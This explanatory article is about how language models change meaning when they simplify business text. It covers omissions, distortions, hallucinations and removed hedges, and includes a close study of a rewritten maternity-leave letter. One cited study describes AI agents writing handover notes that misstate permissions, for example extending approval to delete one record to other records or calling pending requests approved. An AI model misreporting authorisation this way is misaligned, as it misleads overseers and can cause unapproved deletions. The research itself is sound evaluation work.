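# Meaning preservation when language models simplify business text

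## What simplifying a text involves and what it means to keep its meaning

Text simplification is rewriting a text in easier language for a given reader while keeping what that reader needs from it. Editors have done this by hand for decades. Companies now also use large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, which can return a plainer letter or report in seconds. Anyone who sends out the new version has to ask whether a reader would draw the same conclusions from it as from the original, called the source text. Few researchers have studied this question directly in business documents, so some of the terms and evidence here come from work on scientific and general text.

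### Business text and the reasons for simplifying it

Business text is what a company writes for people who have to act on it, such as letters to customers, notices of changed terms, annual reports, disclosures that regulators require, and technical advisories about product faults. Specialists usually write it, often for readers who are not specialists.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a Consumer Duty that requires financial firms to give customers the information they need, at the right time and in a form they can understand. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) reports that one adult in seven has literacy skills at or below those of a 9-to-11-year-old, and that 34% have poor or low financial numeracy. Clearer communication can also save a firm money. One firm in the review found where customers got stuck during a sale, tested improvements, and then received fewer helpline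 calls. A smaller firm gave its renewal letter larger print, a 100-word summary and clearer next steps. Follow-up calls showed that customers better understood how to cancel and what their excess was (the part of a claim they pay themselves). The FCA gives no figures for either case.

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU directive, requires that information about consumer banking services be no harder than B2, the upper intermediate level of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages. Letters to the general public often aim one level lower, at B1. The B2 rule has applied since 28 June 2025, but its scope is disputed. In *The Understandability of Accessible Consumer Banking Services Disclosures*, Tjon Akon (2025) argues that it covers only the disclosures the Act itself requires, not contracts or disclosures required by other banking directives. Supervisors may read it more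 broadly. Tjon Akon also notes a drawback of such rules: banning jargon can make a text longer and more ambiguous.

Vehomäki and Kaski (2026), in *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, worked on simplifying the short public notices that describe software flaws. Executives who make security decisions need the information in these notices but often cannot follow it. Plain versions take time to write, and the number of notices is rising fast. These are the usual reasons for giving the work to a language model.

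### How simplification differs from summarising and light editing

Summarisation shortens a text by keeping only the main points, whereas simplification doesn't aim to drop content. Simplification can easily make a text longer, because a plain explanation of a technical term takes more words than the term. The flaw descriptions that Vehomäki and Kaski collected averaged 44 words, and the versions simplified by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 55. Gemma 3, a small open model, cut them to an average of 35 words but made them harder to read by the standard readability formula. The FCA similarly tells firms that good simplification is "not only shortening text" but also organising it so that customers can act on what matters.

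*SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of simplification, plain language for a general audience and easy language for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. Most business simplification aims at plain language.

Light editing is a smaller job than either. An editor corrects the grammar, replaces a word, perhaps splits a sentence, and leaves the rest unchanged, so the untouched sentences need no checking.

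A language model usually rewrites the whole text from the first word to the last, even when the result looks like a light edit. At each step, it uses the source text and everything it has produced so far to compute which word (or piece of a word) is likely to come next, then adds one. Nothing in this procedure locks the parts that should stay the same. A date stays the same only if the model reproduces it correctly, so any detail can change, including in sentences that nobody wanted changed.

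Vehomäki and Kaski found that GPT-4o mostly kept version numbers intact without being told to, but in one notice it rounded 4.3000000025 to 4.3. An administrator using the plain version to find out which copies have the flaw would look for the wrong number. Färber and colleagues, whose system runs on GPT-4o and Llama models from the same period, give a sample rewrite that keeps the digits but loses their meaning. The source, a scientific abstract on image recognition, reports "top-1 and top-5 error rates" of 37.5% and 17.0%, meaning how often the program's best guess was wrong and how often the right answer was missing from its five best guesses. In the rewrite, the program makes a mistake "only 37.5% of the top time", which makes no sense. A check that only compared the numbers in the two texts would miss this error.

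### What a readability score measures

A readability score is a number that estimates how hard a text is to read from features such as sentence length and word length. The one that turns up most often in simplification research is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, worked out for the US Navy. They tested the reading ability of 531 enlisted personnel and had them fill the gaps in passages from Navy training manuals, 18 in all, with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as suitable for a school grade if half the readers at that grade filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the grade:

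Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Take an invented refund notice, one sentence long:

> The company will reimburse customers who return goods within thirty days of delivery, up to a maximum of two hundred pounds per order, except in respect of personalised items.

The sentence has 29 words and 51 syllables. In the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula, the first term is 0.39 × 29 = 11.31 and the second is 11.8 × (51 ÷ 29) = 20.75. Subtracting 15.59 gives a grade of about 16.5, roughly the end of a four-year US college degree.

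If "within thirty days" is changed to "after thirty days", customers have to wait a month before sending anything back, but the grade is still 16.5 because both words have two syllables. The formula takes only one document as input, so it cannot show whether a simplified text agrees with its source. It is also a rough measure of difficulty. Kincaid and colleagues considered such formulas accurate only to within one grade, and noted that a writer can lower the result simply by cutting sentences in two. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, found that readability measures in general correlate poorly with people's judgements of how simple a simplified English text is and how well it keeps the meaning.

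### Which changes count as errors

Finding errors in meaning requires comparing the simplified text with its source. In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) sorted errors into four groups and tried this taxonomy on scientific sentences that language models had simplified for a 2024 contest. Fluency errors are garbled, repeated or self-contradictory wording. Alignment errors are responses in the wrong form, such as a rewrite with stray formatting symbols or an unrelated question added. A proofreader would catch most errors in these two groups without seeing the source. The other two groups, information errors and simplification errors, matter for meaning, and Vendeville and colleagues define them with sets of facts.

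They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the company, reimburses at most, two hundred pounds per order). Let S be the set of facts in the source text, G the set in the generated text, and I the set that matters for the purpose of the simplification. All facts in S and I are assumed to be true. Comparing the three sets gives five cases, which the refund notice can illustrate. The symbol ∩ means "in both", ∪ means "in either", and the minus sign removes the facts in the set that follows it.

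| Case | Set | Error? | In the refund notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of informative content | (S ∩ I) − G | Yes | The thirty-day limit disappears |
| Out-of-scope generation | G − (S ∪ I) | Yes | A remark appears about the growth of online shopping |
| Legitimate deletion | S − I − G | No | A reference to an internal policy number, if the notice had one, disappears |
| Clarification | (G ∩ I) − S | No | A short explanation of "personalised" appears |
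| Potential clarification | I − S − G | No | The return address is missing from both versions |

(The formula they print for out-of-scope generation is G − I, which would also catch unimportant source facts that the rewrite keeps. Their description, facts that are new and not important, fits the set in the table.)

The potential clarification matters more than its name suggests. A customer can't use the refund notice without an address, and rewriting can't supply one, so either someone at the company adds it or the model makes one up.

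The remaining errors change a fact without adding or removing one. Vendeville and colleagues call a generated statement that contradicts the source a faithfulness hallucination, and one that contradicts general knowledge a factuality hallucination. A rewrite can also replace a concept with one that is too broad or too narrow. In one of their examples, a vaccine that prevents measles in children becomes "This vaccine prevents diseases." In another, a study of climate change and wildlife becomes a study of climate change and polar bears.

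The scheme fits business text less well because notices and contracts are full of conditions, which are hard to express in triples. If a rewrite of the refund notice drops the phrase about thirty days, the triple (the company, reimburses, customers) stays the same, but the company now promises much more. The taxonomy has the same problem with its own examples. A sentence saying that aspirin lowers the risk of heart attack in patients over 50, but not in younger ones, is simplified to "It reduces the risk of heart attack". The taxonomy correctly lists this as both an overgeneralisation and a loss of content.

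Everything in the table depends on I, which depends on the reader. Vendeville and colleagues point out that technical details in a scientific document may be dispensable in a version for language learners but crucial in one for non-experts who want to understand the findings. Similarly, a customer who wants a refund doesn't need the policy number, but the employee who handles the complaint does. The international plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1, also starts from the reader. Its definition, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard*, refers throughout to intended readers, who should be able to find what they need, understand it and use it. The first of the four principles in the International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* is "Readers get what they need", which comes before anything about easy wording. Whether a deletion is an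 error therefore depends on who the text is for, and a company that asks a model to "simplify this" without naming the reader leaves that decision to the model.

This dependence probably explains some of the disagreement among the annotators who applied the taxonomy. Ten annotators made 2,659 annotations and found at least one error in 69% of cases. Loss of informative content was the most common error at 20%, followed by out-of-scope generation at 16% and contradictions of the source at 14%. These rates are for scientific text and systems from 2024, and they are uncertain even for those because the annotators often disagreed. On 104 items that five annotators all labelled, agreement was 0.26 on simplification errors and 0.02 on information errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

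More recent work suggests that models still add unwanted content. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of English and French text, found that added information was the main error. In its example, about monitoring a baby's heartbeat when the mother is admitted to hospital, the model spelled out two abbreviations, which helps a lay reader, and then added a sentence placing the test in the delivery room. The researchers compared the output with a human's simplification, so they counted both the helpful addition and the doubtful one. The 2026 round of the same contest had a separate task for additions and similar failures. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) lists the task's error types, which include "ungrounded injection", meaning content with no basis in the source, and leaked instructions.

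### The refund notice in four versions

Meaning preservation is the degree to which the new version lets its reader draw the conclusions the source supports, and no others that matter. In principle, one can test it by breaking both texts into claims, which are single checkable statements, and checking whether each text entails the other's claims, meaning that the claims must be true if the text is. The model has invented and altered nothing if the source entails every claim in the new version, and it has lost nothing if the new version entails every source claim the reader needs. Researchers have automated such comparisons, sometimes with a language-model judge, a model that scores another model's output or looks for errors in it.

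A faithful version of the refund notice for customers could be:

> If you return goods within thirty days of delivery, we will give you your money back. The most we will pay is two hundred pounds per order. This offer does not cover personalised items.

The simplified version keeps the time limit, the cap and the exception. At 34 words, it is longer than the source, and its reading grade is 5.8.

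Deleting the last sentence lowers the grade to 5.4 but creates an omission, which means the new version lacks information from the source that the reader needs. The remaining text is true of most orders, but a customer who sends back an engraved watch will expect a refund and have a fair complaint when none comes.

A distortion is information carried over but changed. Suppose the first sentence now begins "If you return goods within thirty days of your order". The deadline is still thirty days, but it now runs from the order instead of delivery, which a quick reader may well miss. A customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive now seems to have only twenty days left, and may not try to return goods 25 days after delivery. This version gets a grade of 5.1. All the faulty versions score as slightly easier than the faithful one, although the gaps are smaller than the formula's margin of error.

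A hallucination is content that the source does not support. An example is the faithful version with one sentence added: "We will send the money within five days." The grade is again 5.1. The new sentence contradicts nothing in the source, tells customers something they would want to know, and may be true. The scheme of Vendeville and colleagues would class it as a clarification if it were true and as out-of-scope generation if it were false, but nobody can tell which by comparing the two texts. Someone would have to ask the people who make the payments. It therefore makes sense to call the sentence a hallucination either way, and to treat an explanation of "personalised" differently because it rests on the meaning of a word already in the source.

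## How rewriting in simpler words changes meaning

Language models tend to change meaning in a few recurring ways when they simplify text. Researchers have measured some of these in experiments, nearly always on scientific or medical text. The others are supported by examples and plausible explanations, but not by good counts.

Language models can change the meaning of a text even when they aren't asked to simplify it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise human-written essays from 2021 in line with expert feedback. The revisions significantly altered the meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. A company that asks a model for plainer wording can therefore expect some changes in meaning that don't come from the simplifying.

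### Changes that experiments have measured

A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a statement as uncertain. Rewriting often removes it, as in this invented notice about a computer failure:

> Before: The failure may have exposed some customer records.
>
> After: The failure exposed customer records.

Anyone who reads the second version will believe in a data breach that the company hasn't confirmed.

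In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewriting changes how certain a sentence sounds. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, to paraphrase or to rewrite as newspaper reports, and 800 sentences from radiology reports, to paraphrase or to simplify for a patient. They then had GPT-5.4 mini judge which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without telling it which was the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments agreed with the average human rating better than a typical single rater's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), though the raters agreed only weakly with each other.

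Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% of the newspaper versions. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in fewer newspaper versions than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%), but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano.

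Models changed certainty less often, at rates from 13% to 27%, when they rewrote radiology findings for patients, the task closest to business simplification. Four of the five models did so less often than when they paraphrased radiology sentences, so easier wording doesn't seem to be the main cause. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models tend to strengthen claims that they endorse when asked, and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of science news, or that training on human ratings rewards confident answers, but they tested neither idea. The study covers no financial or legal text.

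A rewrite can also claim too much by widening what a statement covers:

> Before: In a trial at 40 shops, the new tills shortened queues by 12%.
>
> After: The new tills shorten queues.

Linguists call a sentence that describes a whole category without giving a quantity a generic. Readers can take a generic about shops to cover some shops, most or all. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for shifts to generics in 4,900 summaries by ten models. A summary can leave out details, but it shouldn't claim more than its source.

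Two coders marked the conclusions of every original and summary as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if any of its conclusions was a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed. One original reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option".

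Some of the requests for a summary also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The figures below are for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had a generalised conclusion. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple request | Generalised conclusions, request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
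| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all models and abstracts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the instruction works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, which they say remains to be tested. The coding could also contribute, because one general sentence was enough for a summary to count as generalised. An instruction that made summaries longer would therefore raise the rate even if no single sentence got worse. The result may not apply to all such instructions, since Belem and colleagues found that more specific ones, such as an order to keep the original level of certainty, helped somewhat.

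The models also generalised more than human experts did. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. These experts write for other experts, and a press office might have generalised more. The criterion is also strict for business purposes, since it counts a change to the present tense, which plain-language editors often prefer, as generalising. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified.

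The two studies found opposite effects of randomness in a model's choice of words. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, the least random setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a common default. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word made changes in certainty 9% to 20% more frequent. The models and measures differ, so both results may be correct, but random word choice can't fully explain the changes in meaning.

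Models may also write overly broad summaries because they read generic statements in the source more broadly than the author intended. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests this explanation after comparing how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpreted such statements. The study tested only interpretation, so the effect on summaries is inferred.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines a task closer to office work, the notes that AI agents write when they hand over a task. Some notes listed permissions that were not in the records. In eight of the nine confirmed cases in the development data, the note either extended an approval to delete one record to other records or described pending requests as approved. Such errors were rare in the main test, though even a rare one matters if someone then deletes the wrong files. Readers confirmed them in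 1 of 1,044 notes by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b, both small models. The true rates may be higher, because people read only the notes that an automatic filter had flagged.

A request for simple language can also make a model leave out some of a word's meanings. A loan company's glossary might explain that "interest" means either the cost of borrowing or a legal share in a property. A simpler version, "Interest is what you pay when you borrow money", would mislead someone who signs a form about an interest in a house.

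Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, tested how simplification affects definitions of 164 English nouns that have several meanings. They asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for a definition, a definition in simple language, or an explanation suited to a five-year-old. An answer counted as complete if it gave every meaning listed in WordNet, a large dictionary database, signalled that there were other meanings, or asked about the context. Depending on the model, 69% to 84% of the ordinary definitions were complete, compared with 22% to 44% of those in simple language and 1% to 16% of those for a five-year-old. A language model scored the answers and agreed with one of the researchers on 86% to 93% of a sample of 450.

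When Ellinger and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning" to the prompt, the completeness of simple definitions rose by 10 to 39 percentage points. They also trained the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 116 pairs of better and worse answers. It then gave complete simple definitions for 76% of words it hadn't trained on, but its text was about one school grade harder to read. The models evidently had the missing information and left it out because they were asked to write simply.

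This test differs from business rewriting because the models had no source text or context, whereas a sentence in a letter usually makes clear which meaning of a term applies. The finding matters most for glossaries, help pages and chatbots that explain terms to customers.

### Changes known mainly from examples

Simplifying often replaces a technical or legal term with an everyday word that covers more:

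> Before: This policy covers any automobile you own.
>
> After: This policy covers any vehicle you own.

Most customers would see no difference if an insurance policy replaced "automobile" with "vehicle". But *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) points out that under Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force, so the reworded policy would cover a bicycle. The problem is worse when a contract uses both terms, because "We cover automobiles but no other vehicles" could become "We cover vehicles but no other vehicles".

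Beauchemin and colleagues use the two words to illustrate why legal meaning needs separate treatment, and did not count how often models confuse them. Under their list of errors, a rewrite is inconsistent if it switches between the words, but not if it always uses "vehicle". A reviewer who checks only for inconsistent wording would therefore miss that "vehicle" covers more.

Replacing specific terms with general ones can also remove names the reader could look up. In a sample rewrite by Färber and colleagues, a "deep convolutional neural network" becomes a "complex computer program" and a named contest becomes "a competition". That is fine for the general public, but a buyer who needs to know which security standard a supplier meets can't find out from a text that says only "a security standard".

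Earlier systems made cruder substitutions. *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (2024) gives an example in which an older program, Control-T5, replaced a phrase about "being proxies for Thaksin", a Thai prime minister, with a claim that Thaksin was a friend of the movement that had demanded his government's resignation. The paper lists this error among the problems that GPT-4 resolved. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" is harder to notice because the result makes sense.

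Splitting a long sentence can remove the words that hold its parts together:

Splitting a sentence to simplify it can remove a condition. For example, "We will refund your deposit if you cancel before the engineer's visit and return the equipment" might become "You can cancel before the engineer's visit. Please return the equipment. We will refund your deposit." The rewrite drops the "if", so the refund no longer clearly depends on cancelling before the visit and returning the equipment.

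The simplified version keeps all the other information but drops the "if", so a customer who keeps the equipment could reasonably expect the money. *Context-Preserving Text Simplification* (2021) warns that splitting sentences without regard to how their parts relate can leave the resulting sentences disconnected.

The only counts here come from *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023), which tested a program that splits sentences using hand-written rules. The program correctly split 97% of sentences with adverbial clauses, which include "if" and "because" clauses, but only 71% to 75% of sentences with relative clauses, which begin with words like "which" or "who". A common error was attaching the relative clause to the wrong noun. For example, "The contractor must inform the bank, which holds the guarantee" might become "The contractor must inform the bank. The contractor holds the guarantee."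 Language models don't follow such rules, so they may have different weak points.

A model can also change a sentence's meaning when it sees the sentence without the surrounding text, for instance because software sends a long document in pieces. It might rewrite "The above does not apply to accounts opened before 2019" as "Accounts opened before 2019 do not qualify". If the paragraph above introduced a monthly fee, the original exempts older accounts from the fee, but the rewrite suggests that they miss out on a benefit.

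*Complexity-Weighted Loss and Diverse Reranking for Sentence Simplification* (2019) found that a system that simplified one sentence at a time sometimes lost track of what pronouns referred to and attributed information to the wrong person or thing. Much newer models can do no better without the surrounding context. Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 short passages from Quebec insurance forms without the rest of the contract, and the law students who rated the results didn't see it either. The researchers acknowledge that people normally analyse a contract as a whole.

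Context may help models preserve meaning. In work by Belem and colleagues, models working on whole academic abstracts changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the claims, well below the rates for single scientific sentences. The comparison is loose because the texts, tasks and scoring method all differed.

If something seems to be missing, the model may supply it from general knowledge:

Rewriting a sentence in simpler words can add information that the original did not contain. For example, "You can appeal to the ombudsman within six months" might become "You can appeal to the ombudsman, a free and independent service, within six months." The original does not say that the service is free or independent.

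*Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) includes examples of a model changing the meaning of short text fragments it had to simplify. One fragment was about somebody who had sworn something under duress, and the model added that the person "didn't really mean" it. Another gave the speed of a computer, and the model named Intel as the maker, although the part of the source shown names no maker. A third was about being near the surface of the Earth, and the model returned a definition of the Earth's surface. These examples come from a list of the outputs that differed most from their sources, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

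In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, readers confirmed that 1.2% of one model's notes and 2.4% of the other's contained invented restrictions that were not in the records. In the development data, most of these notes stated that publishing to an internal wiki required approval. The models may have picked this up from the many companies that have such a rule, but the study does not trace the cause.

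A model can also add stock phrases that are typical of a text's topic or genre. "Your fixed-term contract ends on 31 May" might become "We are sorry to see you go. Your contract ends on 31 May", although the customer has not decided to leave and may want to renew. This may explain the mistaken congratulations that ChatGPT put into a business letter in *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?* (Janssen, Raven and colleagues, 2026).

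When Belem and colleagues asked language models to rewrite scientific findings in newspaper style, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", which make a tentative result sound settled. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and changed certainty least often. Human-written news articles about the same findings changed certainty in only 24% of cases, so the models were not just reproducing journalists' average habits. The experiment tested only newspaper style, so it is conjecture that a request for plain language would produce stock phrases in ordinary letters.

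Numbers suffer when a model treats them as detail:

> Before: Your interest rate will rise from 4.8% to 5.2%.
>
> After: Your interest rate will stay at around 5%.

Each rounding is defensible, but together they hide the increase. Apart from cases like the version number that GPT-4o rounded, the evidence is mostly indirect. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) uses a prompt for simplifying text for readers with intellectual disabilities. The prompt forbids changing "2000" people to "many people" and requires dates to stay exactly as they are. Its writers evidently considered such errors likely enough to rule them out in advance.

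A model can also put the right kind of number in the wrong place. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY had models summarise financial passages ten times each. The passages were full of similar names and nearby figures, which are easy to mix up. In 99% of the cases with an error, the ten summaries were so alike that software grouped them as having a single meaning, so running the request again would not have alerted anyone. The models may not have repeated the same mistake each time, since the software could also have grouped summaries that differed in one figure.

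### Text that is vague on purpose

Some business documents deliberately have no single meaning to preserve, so the examples above don't cover them. Janssen and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on policy writing, describe how groups with different interests negotiate such texts. The writers often leave them vague so that each group can accept them, which may matter more than readability.

Take an invented agreement between a company's management and its staff council:

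> The company will make every reasonable effort to avoid compulsory redundancies.

The council may read this as close to a promise, while the finance director may think it leaves plenty of room for redundancies. A model asked for a clearer version could write "We will only make people redundant if there is no other way" or "We will try to keep everyone, but some people may lose their jobs". Both are easy to understand, but the original entails neither, and each favours one side's reading. A reader of either version would draw a conclusion the parties never agreed on.

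Plain words can still be vague. "We will do everything we reasonably can to avoid forcing people out of their jobs" is simpler than the original and about as vague. Whether models would keep that vagueness is an open question. They tend to make scientific sentences more certain, which suggests that they often wouldn't, but this extrapolates from scientific to business text.

The argument against preserving vagueness is that plain wording exposes questions the author should have settled. If nobody at the company can explain what a "reasonable effort" includes, the company is better off finding out before the redundancies than during a court case. Professional editors do something similar. According to Janssen and colleagues, they don't have to fix every unclear passage themselves, but can return it to the author or ask for input and resolve it together.

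This argument is convincing when one organisation controls the text. If a letter promises customers "reasonable notice" of a price rise, the company can improve it by choosing a number of days. The argument is much weaker for a negotiated text, because neither side can settle the question alone and a clearer version may commit one of them to something it refused to sign. It also depends on somebody noticing that the wording has more than one reading. An editor can phone the author to ask, but a model told only to make the text clearer can pick one reading without flagging the others, and then neither side may find out that there was a choice.

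## Professional editors and ChatGPT rewriting the same business letters

People also change meaning when they rewrite a text, so judging language models fairly requires comparing them with good editors working on the same documents. Janssen and colleagues did this with four Dutch business letters. Their article came out in February 2026, but ChatGPT wrote its versions in late 2023 and early 2024, so the results describe an old system.

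### Three editors and three prompts

The four letters and emails came from different organisations and were 13 to 29 sentences long. Three editors from one Dutch agency, whom the article calls Ann, Derek and Hank, rewrote all of them. Each editor had more than 20 years' experience. Their only instruction was to make each text a good letter because, according to Janssen and colleagues, clients never ask for anything more specific. The researchers recorded the editors' screens and interviewed them straight afterwards. All three read the whole letter before changing anything, moved the essential information forward and aimed for level B1, although nobody had asked for it. They took an average of 13 minutes per letter.

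ChatGPT then rewrote the same letters under three prompts:

- The open prompt asked it to make the text reader-friendly.
- The B1 prompt was "Rewrite this text to B1 level".
- The eight-step prompt copied the editors' routine. ChatGPT had to find the letter's problems; identify its purpose, topic, audience and central question; gather the relevant information; put the most important parts first; rewrite the letter; avoid five faults of style, such as the passive voice; bring the text to B1; and do a final check.

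None of these prompts included an instruction to leave the content unchanged. The final check in the eight-step prompt was whether the text was "now optimized", not whether it agreed with the original. ChatGPT answered each prompt once per letter, which gave 12 texts to compare with the editors' 12.

### The maternity-leave letter

Janssen and colleagues analyse one letter closely, the longest of the four. Keerpunt, a company that provides occupational health services, is writing to an employer who has reported an employee's pregnancy. The letter explains which benefits the employer has to request from UWV, the Dutch agency that pays them. The analysis compares Ann's version with the one ChatGPT wrote under the open prompt, which the researchers consider closest to what an ordinary user would type. Here are the main points of substance in the three texts, translated from Dutch and shortened:

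| Point | Original | ChatGPT, open prompt | Ann |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applying for maternity pay | The employer has to | The employer can, and doing it on time is important | Mandatory |
| When to apply | Between four and two weeks before leave | No later than four weeks before leave, but no later than two | Between four and two weeks before leave |
| Return to work | Agree on the date and the contract hours | Discuss it now, with any change in working hours | Missing |
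| When sickness benefit may apply | Pregnancy-related complaints stop her working before leave, or she can't fully return afterwards | Pregnancy-related complaints stop her working before leave or immediately after | She stops working early, or can't fully return afterwards |
| What to report to UWV | Full or partial return to work, or full sickness again | Partial return and full absence | Same as the original |
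| Ill six to four weeks before the due date, with leave not yet started | The sick days come off her leave | This may affect the length of her leave | The sick days come off her leave |
| Who decides which benefit she gets | Nobody named | Nobody named | "We" |

ChatGPT began with "Congratulations on the upcoming expansion of your team!" The employee is pregnant and about to go on leave, so the team isn't expanding. Janssen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT picked up a stock phrase from other texts about pregnancy. The sentence is a hallucination and would embarrass Keerpunt, but it probably wouldn't change what an employer does.

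ChatGPT also made a less noticeable but more important change in the same paragraph. The original opens by reminding employers that they need to apply for maternity pay, and ChatGPT replaced the reminder with an offer of information about "the steps" for applying. Janssen and colleagues object that there is only one step, which seems minor, but they don't comment on the loss of the employer's duty to apply. According to UWV's *About maternity pay*, applying is the employer's responsibility. Most employers would probably still apply, since ChatGPT did write that it is important to do so in time.

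ChatGPT got the application deadline wrong. If the employee's leave starts on 1 June, the original letter lets the employer apply from 4 May to 18 May. UWV's *arranging maternity pay for your employee* gives the same window, two to four weeks before the leave. In ChatGPT's version, the employer has to apply "no later than four weeks before, but no later than two weeks before", which makes both 4 May and 18 May the last day. An employer who follows the first date might apply in April, before the window opens, or read the letter on 11 May and think it is too late, although a week remains.

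The error is in the Dutch rewrite, not the translation. ChatGPT replaced "maximaal" (at most) with "uiterlijk" (at the latest), which turned the earliest date into a deadline. Both numbers are still there, so comparing numbers would again miss the error. A careful proofreader might notice that the new version makes no sense, but could not tell from it alone which date to keep.

Janssen and colleagues examine this paragraph in detail, criticising a long, nested sentence, a wrong linking word and a redundant verb. They also object to the change from "UWV pays" to "UWV will handle the payment", which they consider a subtle but significant shift. They do not mention the deadline error here or in their list of the version's notable errors. They may have left it out for lack of space, but it is arguably the most harmful error in the letter, and anyone who relies on the published analysis would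 not know about it.

**Return to work.** The researchers count ChatGPT's next paragraph as an improvement because it makes clear that the employer should discuss actual working hours and not just the terms of the contract. But the original refers to contract hours. Keerpunt may have meant either or both, and nobody in the study could ask. The two are not interchangeable, since someone may well work the same contract hours on different days after having a baby. ChatGPT also turns "concrete arrangements" into a discussion.

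ChatGPT narrowed the rule about who can get sickness benefit. Under UWV's rules, an employee has a right to it if she falls ill because of pregnancy or childbirth at any time outside her maternity leave. ChatGPT wrote that the employer can apply for it if she drops out of work before the start of the leave "or immediately after". Janssen and colleagues read this as immediately after the start, which would be wrong because UWV keeps paying maternity pay to someone who falls ill during her leave. Even if it means after the end of the leave, the word "immediately" excludes a woman who goes back to work in September and has complications from the birth in November. The original also covers an employee who can return only part-time, but ChatGPT's sentence leaves her out.

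ChatGPT also dropped the duty to report a full return to work. The original asks the employer to tell UWV when the employee is back at work, fully or partially, or is fully sick again. ChatGPT's version asks for reports of "both partial return to work and complete absence". An employer whose employee has recovered completely would find nothing to report, although UWV requires employers to report a recovery unless the employee goes straight into maternity leave. The researchers don't list this omission in their published analysis either, and say only that the sentence doesn't connect properly with the one before it.

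Maternity leave can start between six and four weeks before the due date. If the employee is ill in those two weeks and hasn't yet started her leave, she gets sickness benefit and the days come off her leave. A woman who starts her leave four weeks before the due date and gives birth on time would normally have 12 of her 16 weeks left after the birth. If she was ill for the whole of the two weeks before her leave started, she has ten. ChatGPT wrote that the illness "may affect the length" of her leave, so an employer could not work out when she will be back, or even whether the leave gets longer or shorter. The usual shift is towards certainty, but here ChatGPT replaced a definite rule with a vague possibility.

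### Who pays whom

Janssen and colleagues found similar but fewer problems in the version that ChatGPT wrote with the eight-step prompt. For example, it misstated who pays benefits to whom. They don't discuss the sentence itself, but such an error could affect an employee's pay. According to UWV's *Uitbetaling zwangerschapsuitkering* (payment of maternity benefit), UWV usually pays the employer every four weeks, and the employer keeps paying the salary, so the employee notices nothing. An employer who believed that UWV was paying the employee directly might stop her wages.

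The original letter may have contributed to this mistake. It states that UWV will pay a maternity benefit during the leave, but not who receives the money, so someone rewriting it as a clear, complete sentence will be tempted to add a recipient. Ann also added one, writing that UWV pays "you", meaning the employer. That is correct in most cases, though an employer and employee can ask UWV to pay the employee instead. By a strict standard, Ann's "you" is also a hallucination, but it is helpful because she knew, or looked up, how the payments work.

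### Changes in the editor's version

According to Janssen and colleagues, only the editors' texts and ChatGPT's B1 texts were free from errors. They also write that Ann preserved the original content, but a comparison with the source doesn't fully support this.

Ann left out the advice about agreeing on a return date and contract hours. The deletion could be legitimate, because this was advice and not a duty, but an employer might well have wanted the advice kept.

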